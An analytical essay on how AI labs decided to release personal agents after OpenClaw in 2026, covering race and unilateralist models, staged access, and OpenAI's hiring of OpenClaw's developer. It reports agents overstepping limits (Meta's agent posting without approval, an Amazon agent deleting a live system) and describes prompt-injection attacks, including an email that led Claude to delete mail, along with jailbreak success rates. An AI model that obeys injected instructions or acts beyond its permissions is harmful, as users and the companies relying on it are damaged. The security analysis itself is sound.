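When several labs each base their decision on marginal risk, they can together cause harm that none of them counted. Suppose that a tool will cause 100 units of harm if anyone releases it, and that further releases add nothing. Five labs each expect at least one of the others to release it, so each puts its own marginal risk at zero, and all five release. Each lab's assessment is correct given what the other labs did, but the five releases together cause 100 units of harm.

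A crude correction would be for each lab to count an equal share of the harm, in this case 20 units. The harm would then at least enter the labs' decisions. But a lab would sometimes hold back when doing so achieved nothing, which is hard to defend to customers or shareholders.

The problem can also develop more slowly, when labs release tools one after another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release adds only slightly to the risk from existing technology but the increases accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the level left by the last one, the total rises by 63%. The report proposes first deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then comparing each release with that fixed level. Better defences across society can also keep the increases small. Without a fixed level, a careless competitor's release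 becomes part of the baseline for everyone else. A safety framework that lets a lab adjust to its rivals carries the same danger.

### When one optimist is enough

Risky releases can happen even if nobody is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which every member cares only about the common good and any member can take an action that significantly affects the others. If each acts on personal judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is best, because only the most optimistic member has to approve of it. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

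Suppose a release would be a mistake, and each of *n* parties has an independent 2% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is about 10% for five parties and about 87% for a hundred.

The unilateralist's curse matters more for a harness than for a frontier model, mainly because many more people can build a harness. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models. Steinberger built his first prototype in an hour on top of a lab's product, so many thousands of programmers could probably have done the same. Even if publishing such a tool was a mistake, somebody was very likely to do it.

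In practice the judgements aren't independent. Developers use the same models and read the same security warnings, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same ones, the chance that at least one of a hundred developers would release would still be 2%. The real chance is somewhere between 2% and the figure for independent judgements, and I don't think anyone has a good way to measure it.

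The formula also assumes that the release is a mistake. If it is a good idea, having many independent developers helps, because one of them will go ahead even when most are too timid. OpenClaw's supporters would say this is what happened.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases, and discuss three ways of implementing it. If every party has a veto, a hundred parties who each have a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a good release will block it 87% of the time. A majority vote does much better in theory. If five independent parties each have a 2% chance of wrongly approving a bad release, the chance that at least three do so is about 1 in 13,000. But a vote needs someone to organise it and make the losers comply, and nobody in open-source software is in a position to do that.

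A developer can follow a weaker version alone by asking why nobody else has released the tool. If several capable teams looked at it and decided it was too dangerous, the developer should be less confident that releasing it is safe. In OpenClaw's case, this would have given only a weak warning, because misjudged demand was probably a major reason the labs hadn't released a similar tool in 2025.

### Racing to be first

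The parties in the curse don't gain anything by being first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study what happens when they do. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The set-up is as follows:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
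- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper then looks for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse/μ*. But it already wins one time in *n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, so it loses *ε/n*. The two balance when

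*s = μ/(en)*

and the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ/(en)*. If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution and the chance is zero.

The paper also gives formulas for two other cases, in which teams know only their own capability or know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
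|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer. A higher *μ* also helps, because precautions then reduce a team's chance of winning by less. Having fewer teams usually makes the race safer too, but if teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

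The race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. A team that learns a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut precautions. Without any information about capabilities, it has to settle on an average level of caution.

Personal assistants fit this model only loosely. The model has one winner, but people can use several assistants, and a late one can still find customers. A lab therefore has less to gain from skipping precautions on an assistant than on an AI system it thinks could decide the whole race. A disaster in the model also ruins everyone, whereas a leaked mailbox mostly hurts the user, the user's contacts and one company.

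The model is more useful for considering how much time precautions take. Steinberger had no review to wait for, while OpenAI put its first computer-using agent through several rounds of review. When checking takes far longer than building, skipping the checks gives a big lead, which corresponds to a low *μ*.

### What rivals did in 2026

The months after OpenClaw give a rough test of these ideas. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* described companies fast-tracking agents that would make OpenClaw's appeal "more palatable to businesses". Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, covered a similar rush in China. The main products came out in roughly this order:

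| Date in 2026 | Product | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic's Claude Cowork | An agent that works with the user's files and tools |
| Late January | NanoClaw, by the Israeli developer Gavriel Cohen | An open-source variant built for tighter security |
| February to March | Tencent's WorkBuddy, MiniMax's MaxClaw, Moonshot's Kimi Claw | Chinese companies' own versions of OpenClaw |
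| Mid-March | NVIDIA's NemoClaw | Free security services to go with OpenClaw |
| Mid-March | Anthropic's Dispatch | A way to start Cowork tasks from a phone |
| March | Perplexity's Personal Computer, in preview | An agent on a Mac with access to local files |
| 29 September | OpenAI's dots | Always-on assistants inside ChatGPT |

Anthropic released Cowork before OpenClaw's audience surged at the end of January, so Cowork can't have been a response to that surge. Anthropic had been working on its own agent for other reasons and may hardly have noticed OpenClaw. Axios reports that Cowork's success drew more users to OpenClaw, its competitor.

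No lab publicly responded in December, when OpenClaw's code was already public but few people used it. So a rival's release probably matters much less than evidence that customers want the product. That evidence also raises the gain a lab can expect from its own release, so it is hard to tell whether the lab is acting out of fear of a rival or interest in a proven market.

Microsoft's change of course was especially sharp. In February its chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus. By May the company was testing ClawPilot, a desktop program based on OpenClaw, with its own employees, and it later offered an assistant called Microsoft Scout. Prompt injection was still unsolved in May, so the danger Nadella had described remained.

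Local governments in China joined the rush. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) to one-person companies, and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for OpenClaw-based breakthroughs in robotics and industry. Gordon reported these offers in the same week that the central government restricted OpenClaw at state agencies, so public officials were pushing *q* up with grants and down with restrictions.

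OpenAI took much longer, even though it had hired Steinberger in February. On 28 September, ClawBeat's *OpenAI's AI agents need to catch up* (2026) summarised a report by The Verge about a planned "24/7 assistant", code-named Aeon, which would enter a crowded market. OpenAI launched dots the next day. Aeon was very probably dots, because the description and date fit so well, though OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed it.

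Earlier reports had also described a persistent mode for Codex. According to Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, the closest product OpenAI announced that day was a cloud version of Codex that lets developers start coding tasks and check on them from a phone. It keeps running without relying on the developer's machine, but it is built for assigned coding tasks, so it may not be everything the reports described. OpenAI has separately described running persistent agents like OpenClaw on its own systems, with Codex's sandbox, automatic review of actions, a separate identity for each agent and records of their actions.

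Meta's assistant Muse had already gone viral by the time OpenAI released dots, and *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) compared dots to Muse, OpenClaw and xAI's Grok Bots. OpenAI had gone months without releasing a rival to these products. It may have been waiting for better safeguards or a better model, in which case competition alone didn't set the release date. A better model is a possible reason because dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier the same month, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

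### Did rivals cut safeguards?

Many of the products that followed OpenClaw had more safeguards, and their makers used this to sell them. Perplexity pitched its agents as the more secure choice. One entrepreneur quoted by Axios called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and thought it could do 90% of what OpenClaw does far more securely. The 90% figure is one user's impression, but businesses were looking for that mix of similar capability and better security.

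Agent tools are easy enough to build that when a careless developer publishes one, a more careful developer can publish a replacement. Cohen wanted to use OpenClaw in his marketing agency but found that it couldn't keep one WhatsApp group separate from another. He worried that a colleague might ask the agent whether he was free one afternoon and learn that he had to take his daughter to ballet. According to *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities*, he spent days using Claude Code to build a version that kept his chats separate, and later closed the agency to start a company around it.

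Selling a product as secure doesn't make it resist attacks, however. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the same Claude model followed hostile instructions slightly more often inside NemoClaw than inside OpenClaw. The tests measured whether attacks succeeded, while NemoClaw's isolation limits the damage after one does, so the result isn't quite a failure of NemoClaw. But a business that buys isolation could easily assume it also makes attacks less likely to succeed.

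Companies also had accidents with their own agents. In March, Meta confirmed to Axios that an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw had posted advice on an internal forum without approval. When an employee followed the advice, staff gained access to sensitive company and customer data. Meta said there was no evidence that anyone had looked at the data. At Amazon's cloud division, someone misconfigured an agent's permissions, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Neither case shows that competition lowered standards, because nobody has published comparable figures from before the rush.

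The clearest loss of a safeguard happened in China. Steinberger had deliberately made OpenClaw awkward to install, the one barrier he had put in front of beginners, and engineers there got people past it without having to change any code. In March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where the company's engineers installed OpenClaw for students, retirees and office workers. Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan (about $72) to install it at people's homes and offices, and also charged to uninstall it.

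Another way to look for cuts is to compare a lab's products over time. In 2025, OpenAI's watch mode required people to supervise Operator while it worked on their email. Shipper found that a dot reads email and filters incoming messages while the user's laptop is closed. OpenAI therefore no longer requires users to watch an agent while it handles their email.

OpenAI put other protections in its place. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a protected workspace for each dot, user-written rules about what it may do on its own, and a separate check before it acts. Since 2 December, a dot has also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords if the user approves. *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (Xcelcor, 2026) notes that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says the model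 never sees the password if the user connects the password manager 1Password. It also says its defences against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it.

It's hard to say whether this reduces safety overall. OpenAI's launch summary for Astra gave no success rate for prompt injections, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the better model makes up for the missing supervision. Shipper had frequent trouble with permissions during several days of testing and advised most people to wait a week or two. That suggests some haste, though permission bugs can make an agent do too little as well as too much.

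In the same week, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns, as Scribner reported, even as it entered a crowded market with another product. There is good evidence that rivals moved faster and let agents work with less supervision, but much weaker evidence that they removed safeguards without replacing them, at least for the labs that publish enough to check.

### Agreeing to hold back

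The two identical labs in the earlier example would both be better off if they could promise each other not to release. Real labs might want such a promise for the same reason. Each could spend longer on safety without losing customers to the other, and neither would need to guess the other's plans.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In their results, talks between labs can also raise the risk of disaster, because the labs learn how close the race is. In the table above, two teams with full enmity and no information face a 50% chance of disaster. If talks halve their enmity but reveal everyone's capability, the chance falls to 42%. If the talks reveal everyone's capability but create no trust, it rises to 67%.

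An agreement also has to include everyone who could break it. That is conceivable for frontier models, which only a few companies can train, but nearly impossible for harnesses. A promise between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2025 would have left out Steinberger, who built OpenClaw. The labs could have made OpenClaw less useful by jointly refusing to serve their models to it, but users could have switched to open-weight models.

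An agreement between labs to delay a release could be illegal in the United States, even if it were workable. Antitrust law generally lets each company decide for itself what to sell but restricts agreements between competitors to sell less. Agreeing to delay a product is close to the kind of deal the law is meant to prevent, even if the companies do it to benefit the public.

A lawsuit in September 2026 showed that this risk is real. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They hope to represent paid subscribers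 nationwide and argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less.

The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement signed by senior employees of several leading labs. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. This is unusually direct evidence that people inside the labs feel the pressure described in the racing model. But the statement is about AI development in general, so it is little evidence of whether the pressure is as strong for a personal assistant.

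The subscribers object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by its own choice. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or another agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So by their own account, they would accept a rule that the government imposed on every lab, even if it had the same effect as the alleged deal.

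The allegation is unproven, and publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from signing a contract to delay a product. But a lab's lawyers could advise against talks even if they expected to win, because a long case would force the companies to hand over internal documents. The threat of a lawsuit could therefore stop conversations that a court would have allowed.

In the essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the discussions "or at least" enabled them, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of cooperation. Labs can probably share details of a newly discovered injection attack with little legal risk, because each stays free to release what it likes. An agreement that no one will launch an unattended assistant before a certain date is much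 harder to defend without a waiver.

The subscribers' argument is somewhat persuasive for personal assistants. Competition after OpenClaw gave people isolated workspaces and tools like NanoClaw, and a pact among the labs could have delayed their own safer products while leaving OpenClaw on the market with its loose defaults. The case for allowing agreements is stronger where one company's mistake could cause a catastrophe and only a few companies could make that mistake.

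## What lies between full release and none

A lab that can't legally agree with its rivals to wait can still limit its own release. The options differ in what they limit:

| What the lab limits | Harm it mainly reduces | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Deliberate misuse, and the number of people an early flaw can hurt | Shuts out people with good reasons to use the tool | Outsiders get in, or the lab picks the wrong people |
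| What the agent may touch | Theft and damage after an attack or a mistake | The agent can do less | Users grant wider access to get their work done |
| Which actions need approval | Mistakes that are hard to reverse | The user's time | People approve without reading |
| Who may read and change the code | Strangers removing the safeguards | Fewer outsiders find and fix flaws | The code leaks, or somebody builds a substitute |
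| Whether the lab can withdraw the model | Harm that would continue after the lab discovers it | Customers depend on a product that may disappear | Users switch to another model |

Labs usually combine several of these, and often tighten one while loosening another.

### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan a browser extension that let Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explained that internal tests couldn't reproduce the variety of user requests and hostile pages found in real use.

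Anthropic had already tested the extension by attacking it, using 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one of them, an email contained a request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's mail without confirmation. The safeguards cut the overall rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

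The pilot also limited what Claude could do. Users granted access site by site, and Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated material altogether. Claude asked for confirmation before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". That is a strong objection to a general release but a weaker one to a pilot. If one hostile email with an 11.2% chance of success had reached all 1,000 testers, it would have compromised about 112 of them. If Anthropic had launched to four million people, roughly the number who tried ChatGPT Agent that summer, the same email would have compromised about 448,000. The real totals would probably have been lower, because Anthropic measured the rate in an autonomous mode that it didn't recommend.

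A small pilot also misses some risks. Anthropic asked for testers whose setups weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, so it learned least about users for whom a failure would be most serious. And criminals have little reason to write attacks for a product with 1,000 users. A pilot with few problems is therefore only weak evidence that a wider release would be safe.

In November 2025 Anthropic launched a new version with stronger safeguards. In 2026 it opened the extension to everyone on a paid plan and, at the same time, loosened the approval rules. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier now compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Users who would rather approve actions themselves can switch this check off. The check also reduces privacy, because it has access to the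 latest screenshot and Anthropic can keep a copy.

By then no attack in the test from the pilot worked against the newest models, so Anthropic retired it and used stronger attacks from professional testers. These were the results:

| Model | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None beyond the model's training | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The strongest available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
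| Claude Opus 5 | None beyond the model's training | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Filters on incoming text and the action classifier | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Filters on incoming text and the action classifier | 0.3% |

The safeguards from November 2025 barely helped against these later attacks, so the extension was probably less secure than Anthropic's tests suggested at the time. Most of the improvement came from a better model, and the new classifier and filters stopped nearly all of the remaining attacks.

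Anthropic widened access after greatly improving its defences, as it had said it would. But the pilot announcement set no target beyond getting the rates "much closer to zero", so outsiders could not have predicted when the extension would be ready.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic worried that users of its Mythos models might harm other people, whereas the testers of Claude for Chrome were mostly at risk of being harmed themselves.

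On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before similar models reached people who would exploit them. It didn't plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

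The restriction failed almost immediately, though apparently without much harm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. According to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems, and the group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking. A lab that vets 50 organisations still depends on the security of their staff and contractors, and of its own suppliers.

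Vetting also shut out many defenders. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access behind the scenes. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could also apply, but they presumably lobby less effectively than banks.

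Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so the restriction could only provide a temporary delay. How much the delay helped depended on how quickly people fixed the flaws. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but the company described checking, disclosing and fixing them as the new bottleneck, so an extra month would have helped less than the number of discoveries suggests.

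In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. About a week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to the vetted group with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic and several outside groups had been testing Fable's safeguards for weeks, so the company presumably wasn't yet satisfied with them on 2 June.

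Offering one model in two versions gives most people most of its abilities, but it also restricts people whose harmless work looks dangerous. Anthropic told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 would block some legitimate security work.

By December 2026, Anthropic had made access to Mythos much more routine:

| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5.2 |
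| Who could use it | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations | Vetted security teams and life scientists, who can apply |
| Price per million tokens (word fragments) in and out | $25 and $125, after free credits | From $8 and $40 |
| Public version | None | Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards |

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also says that, as a default condition, the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, with an exception for some existing security customers. Security teams apply through a verification programme that has had three tiers since October. Blanco (2026) lists them in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. On 30 November, Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud service for government, according to its *Verified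 U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI began with wider access but a less capable model. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gave people who proved their identity fewer refusals when doing security work. According to Willison (2026), people verified their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, which an outside company processed.

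On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse a finished program without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted clear criteria and automated checks instead of case-by-case decisions. Willison pointed out that users still had to apply separately for the best tools, so OpenAI's approach resembled Anthropic's more than the announcement suggested.

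An identity check discourages misuse because the lab knows whom to report. But the lab still learns little about what a person intends to do, and a criminal can use stolen documents or take over an employee's account. OpenAI therefore also considers how much of a customer's use it can see. It may restrict its more permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't keep, or who reach the models through another company's platform. Similarly, when an agent runs in an independent harness, the lab may know who pays for the model but not what the agent can access.

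By November OpenAI had become more restrictive. According to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026), it at first offered its next security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a small number of approved customers because of concern that attackers could use it to make their attacks much more powerful. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. Anthropic, meanwhile, had moved from choosing partners to taking applications. The two labs ended up with fairly similar systems for granting access, which suggests that a model's danger influences release decisions more than the principles the labs announced in April.

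Checks like these would be much less useful for a personal assistant. They protect the public from malicious users, but the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, and verifying users' identities wouldn't make their inboxes safer. A lab could instead limit access to people who know how to isolate an agent, but that would exclude most of the customers it wants.

### Codex and Claude Code

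OpenAI publishes the harness of its Codex command-line tool, while Anthropic keeps the code of Claude Code closed.

Because the Codex harness is open source, a user can delete the code that asks for approval, but can't remove the monitoring on OpenAI's servers or train the model to refuse less. Outsiders can also check how the sandbox works and propose fixes. Closing the code would make safeguards harder to remove, but most users never edit a harness, and those who would can often write their own.

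Keeping Claude Code closed also didn't stop people from building on it. Steinberger needed permission to run the program for his first prototype of OpenClaw, but he didn't need its source code. The 2026 leak then gave tens of thousands of people the code. There is no good public evidence that either tool's licence has reduced the harm it causes, and the tools' default permissions probably matter more.

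A harness can still be worth restricting if it makes a model much better at something dangerous. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that sophisticated harnesses were drawing increasingly strong cyber abilities out of existing models. In June, Anthropic offered the tools it had built for finding software flaws only to trusted security teams that asked for them. This is staged release applied to a harness. Its weakness is that Anthropic can refuse new applicants but can't make earlier recipients delete their copies or be sure that nobody has passed them on.

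### Taking a model back

A lab can still cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. An OpenClaw user running Fable 5 would have kept the harness, the notes and the connected accounts, but the agent could not have done anything without another model.

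Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic had seen found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost all new releases. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Anthropic later restored public access to Fable 5.

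Nobody could have withdrawn a model whose weights were public. But the ability to withdraw a model has drawbacks as well as safety benefits. Customers lose the product whether or not the reason is good, and a government can order a withdrawal too. Some customers will keep a second supplier in case it happens again, which makes the next withdrawal less effective.

### OpenClaw and the Claude subscriptions

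A lab can also influence a harness it doesn't own by controlling access to its model. It can refuse certain accounts, charge more, or attach conditions such as monitoring. Anthropic tried refusing accounts and charging more with OpenClaw.

Anthropic blocked individual accounts first, including that of Steinberger's friend, and on 4 April it made all subscribers pay separately to use OpenClaw. By mid-June they could use it within their ordinary plan limits again. OpenAI, by contrast, let people sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT subscription. In May, Axios described OpenAI as trying to win customers who were leaving Claude over its limits.

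Cost best explains what Anthropic did. The Next Web's estimate of a fiftyfold rise in some users' costs implies that the heaviest users had been paying as little as 2% of the metered price.

Safety is a poor explanation for the restriction, because anyone who paid the higher price could run the same agent with the same permissions and no sandbox. If Anthropic had been worried mainly about hijacked mailboxes, it would have had little reason to let people pay to avoid the restriction. The restriction may have reduced the number of agents running, but that looks like a side effect.

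Competition is harder to rule out as a motive. Anthropic acted seven weeks after Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, and it kept its own agents inside the flat-rate plans. It could have controlled costs by applying the same limit to every heavy user, whichever harness they chose. But OpenClaw's users were buying Anthropic's models, and driving them away helped OpenAI. Anthropic also backed down within about ten weeks, and the June arrangement is close to the neutral limit that a company worried only about cost would choose. Competition may have made it easier to single out other companies' tools, but the evidence for this is mostly the timing.

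The effect on safety could even have been bad. Users can change OpenClaw's model with a one-line command, and their stored memory and connections stay on their own machine (FitzGerald, 2026, *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*). In Wei and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded about 21 percentage points more often against Kimi K2.5, a cheaper open-weight model, than against Claude Sonnet 4.6. At those rates, if 1,000 users under attack switched from Claude to Kimi, about 210 more of them would be compromised.

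A lab that wants to make an outside harness safer should probably keep serving it and add protections on its own servers. Price increases and bans work only if users have no alternative, and they are least effective for the lab whose model is most resistant to attacks.

### Removing a skill before an open release

A lab that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, so it has to build its safeguards into the model before release. The Chinese lab Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026. It left material about cyberattacks out of the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

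The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. The new one would have scored 57.5 points higher without the change, which removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of that gain. The released model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also restore some of a model's missing hacking knowledge through further training. That takes money and expertise, so withholding the knowledge may stop amateurs but barely slow a well-funded group. It also makes the model somewhat less useful to defenders and does nothing to prevent prompt injection, since the model can still follow malicious instructions in an email.

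### A withheld agent still runs inside the lab

All these limits apply to outsiders. A lab that keeps an agent from the public usually goes on using it, often because it is the best one the lab has. Anthropic's staff connected early versions of Claude for Chrome to their calendars and email before any of the 1,000 testers had access. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview for weeks before announcing it, and the model found nearly all the flaws identified in that period without human direction.

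Internal use exposes far fewer people than public release, and the lab can record everything and stop an agent quickly. But each agent may have access to much more. A hijacked agent inside a lab might reach unreleased models, customer data or the code that monitors other agents, whereas a hijacked home assistant can leak a mailbox. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune.

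Holding an agent back also leaves only the lab's own security team to look for flaws. That team may be more skilled than most of the people who found OpenClaw's problems, but it is small, and it works for a company that wants the agent to succeed.

In a staged release, a lab's staff normally get the newest model first, with the fewest restrictions. Outsiders rarely have any say over this internal use. The June order was an exception because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else.

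## What OpenAI did when it hired OpenClaw's developer and funded the project

Anthropic, as a supplier, had changed what OpenClaw's users paid for Claude, whereas OpenAI hired OpenClaw's developer, Steinberger. On 14 February 2026 he announced on his blog that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a non-profit foundation. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but that he had already spent 13 years building a company and didn't want to do it again. He wanted to make an agent that even his mother could use, which he said would take access to the newest models and research, and more thought about safety.

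Shortly before the announcement, Steinberger told Fridman that he was weighing offers from Meta and OpenAI, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had tried OpenClaw and sent him comments on it. He would accept either offer only if the project stayed open source. He suggested an arrangement like Chromium, the open browser code that Google develops and bases Chrome on.

This condition mattered mainly for future versions. Anyone could already copy the existing code under the MIT licence, and no buyer could have revoked that right. But a buyer could have put all new work into a closed product and stopped maintaining the public version.

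Sam Altman confirmed the arrangement on X the next day. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported his statement that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" and remain open source, with continued support from OpenAI. OpenAI was already sponsoring the project before the hire. Altman expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*. Neither man mentioned a purchase of the project, and Steinberger later wrote on X that "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw."

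Setting up the foundation took longer. It was almost ready in mid-April but still waiting for a US bank account, according to *OpenClaw Foundation*, anonymous notes on a talk. Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation*, a profile on a job site, gives 8 July as the launch date. So for nearly five months after the announcement, an OpenAI employee ran the project while the foundation meant to guarantee its independence was still being set up.

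### Hiring, donating, supplying and owning

News reports often described all of this as OpenAI "backing" OpenClaw. The word covers several relationships that give OpenAI different kinds of influence:

| Relationship | What OpenAI did | What OpenAI can influence | If OpenAI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employing the developer | Hired Steinberger, who leads a team there called Claw Labs | How Steinberger spends his working time | The project has to pay its leader or find another |
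| Donating money | Became a major donor to the foundation | Perhaps the foundation's plans, if it comes to depend on the money | The foundation needs other donors |
| Supplying model use | Covers the cost of running its models for the project | Which models the maintainers know best | The maintainers pay or switch models |
| Supplying engineering | Provided a security scanner, an audit and the first version of a business edition | Which problems the project solves first | The code and fixes remain |
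| Owning the project | Did not buy it | Nothing | Nothing changes |

Owning an open-source project gives less control than owning most software, because anyone can use and sell the code. The owner mostly controls the project's name, its accounts, and which changes go into the official version. That version matters most for safety because most people install it and keep its default settings.

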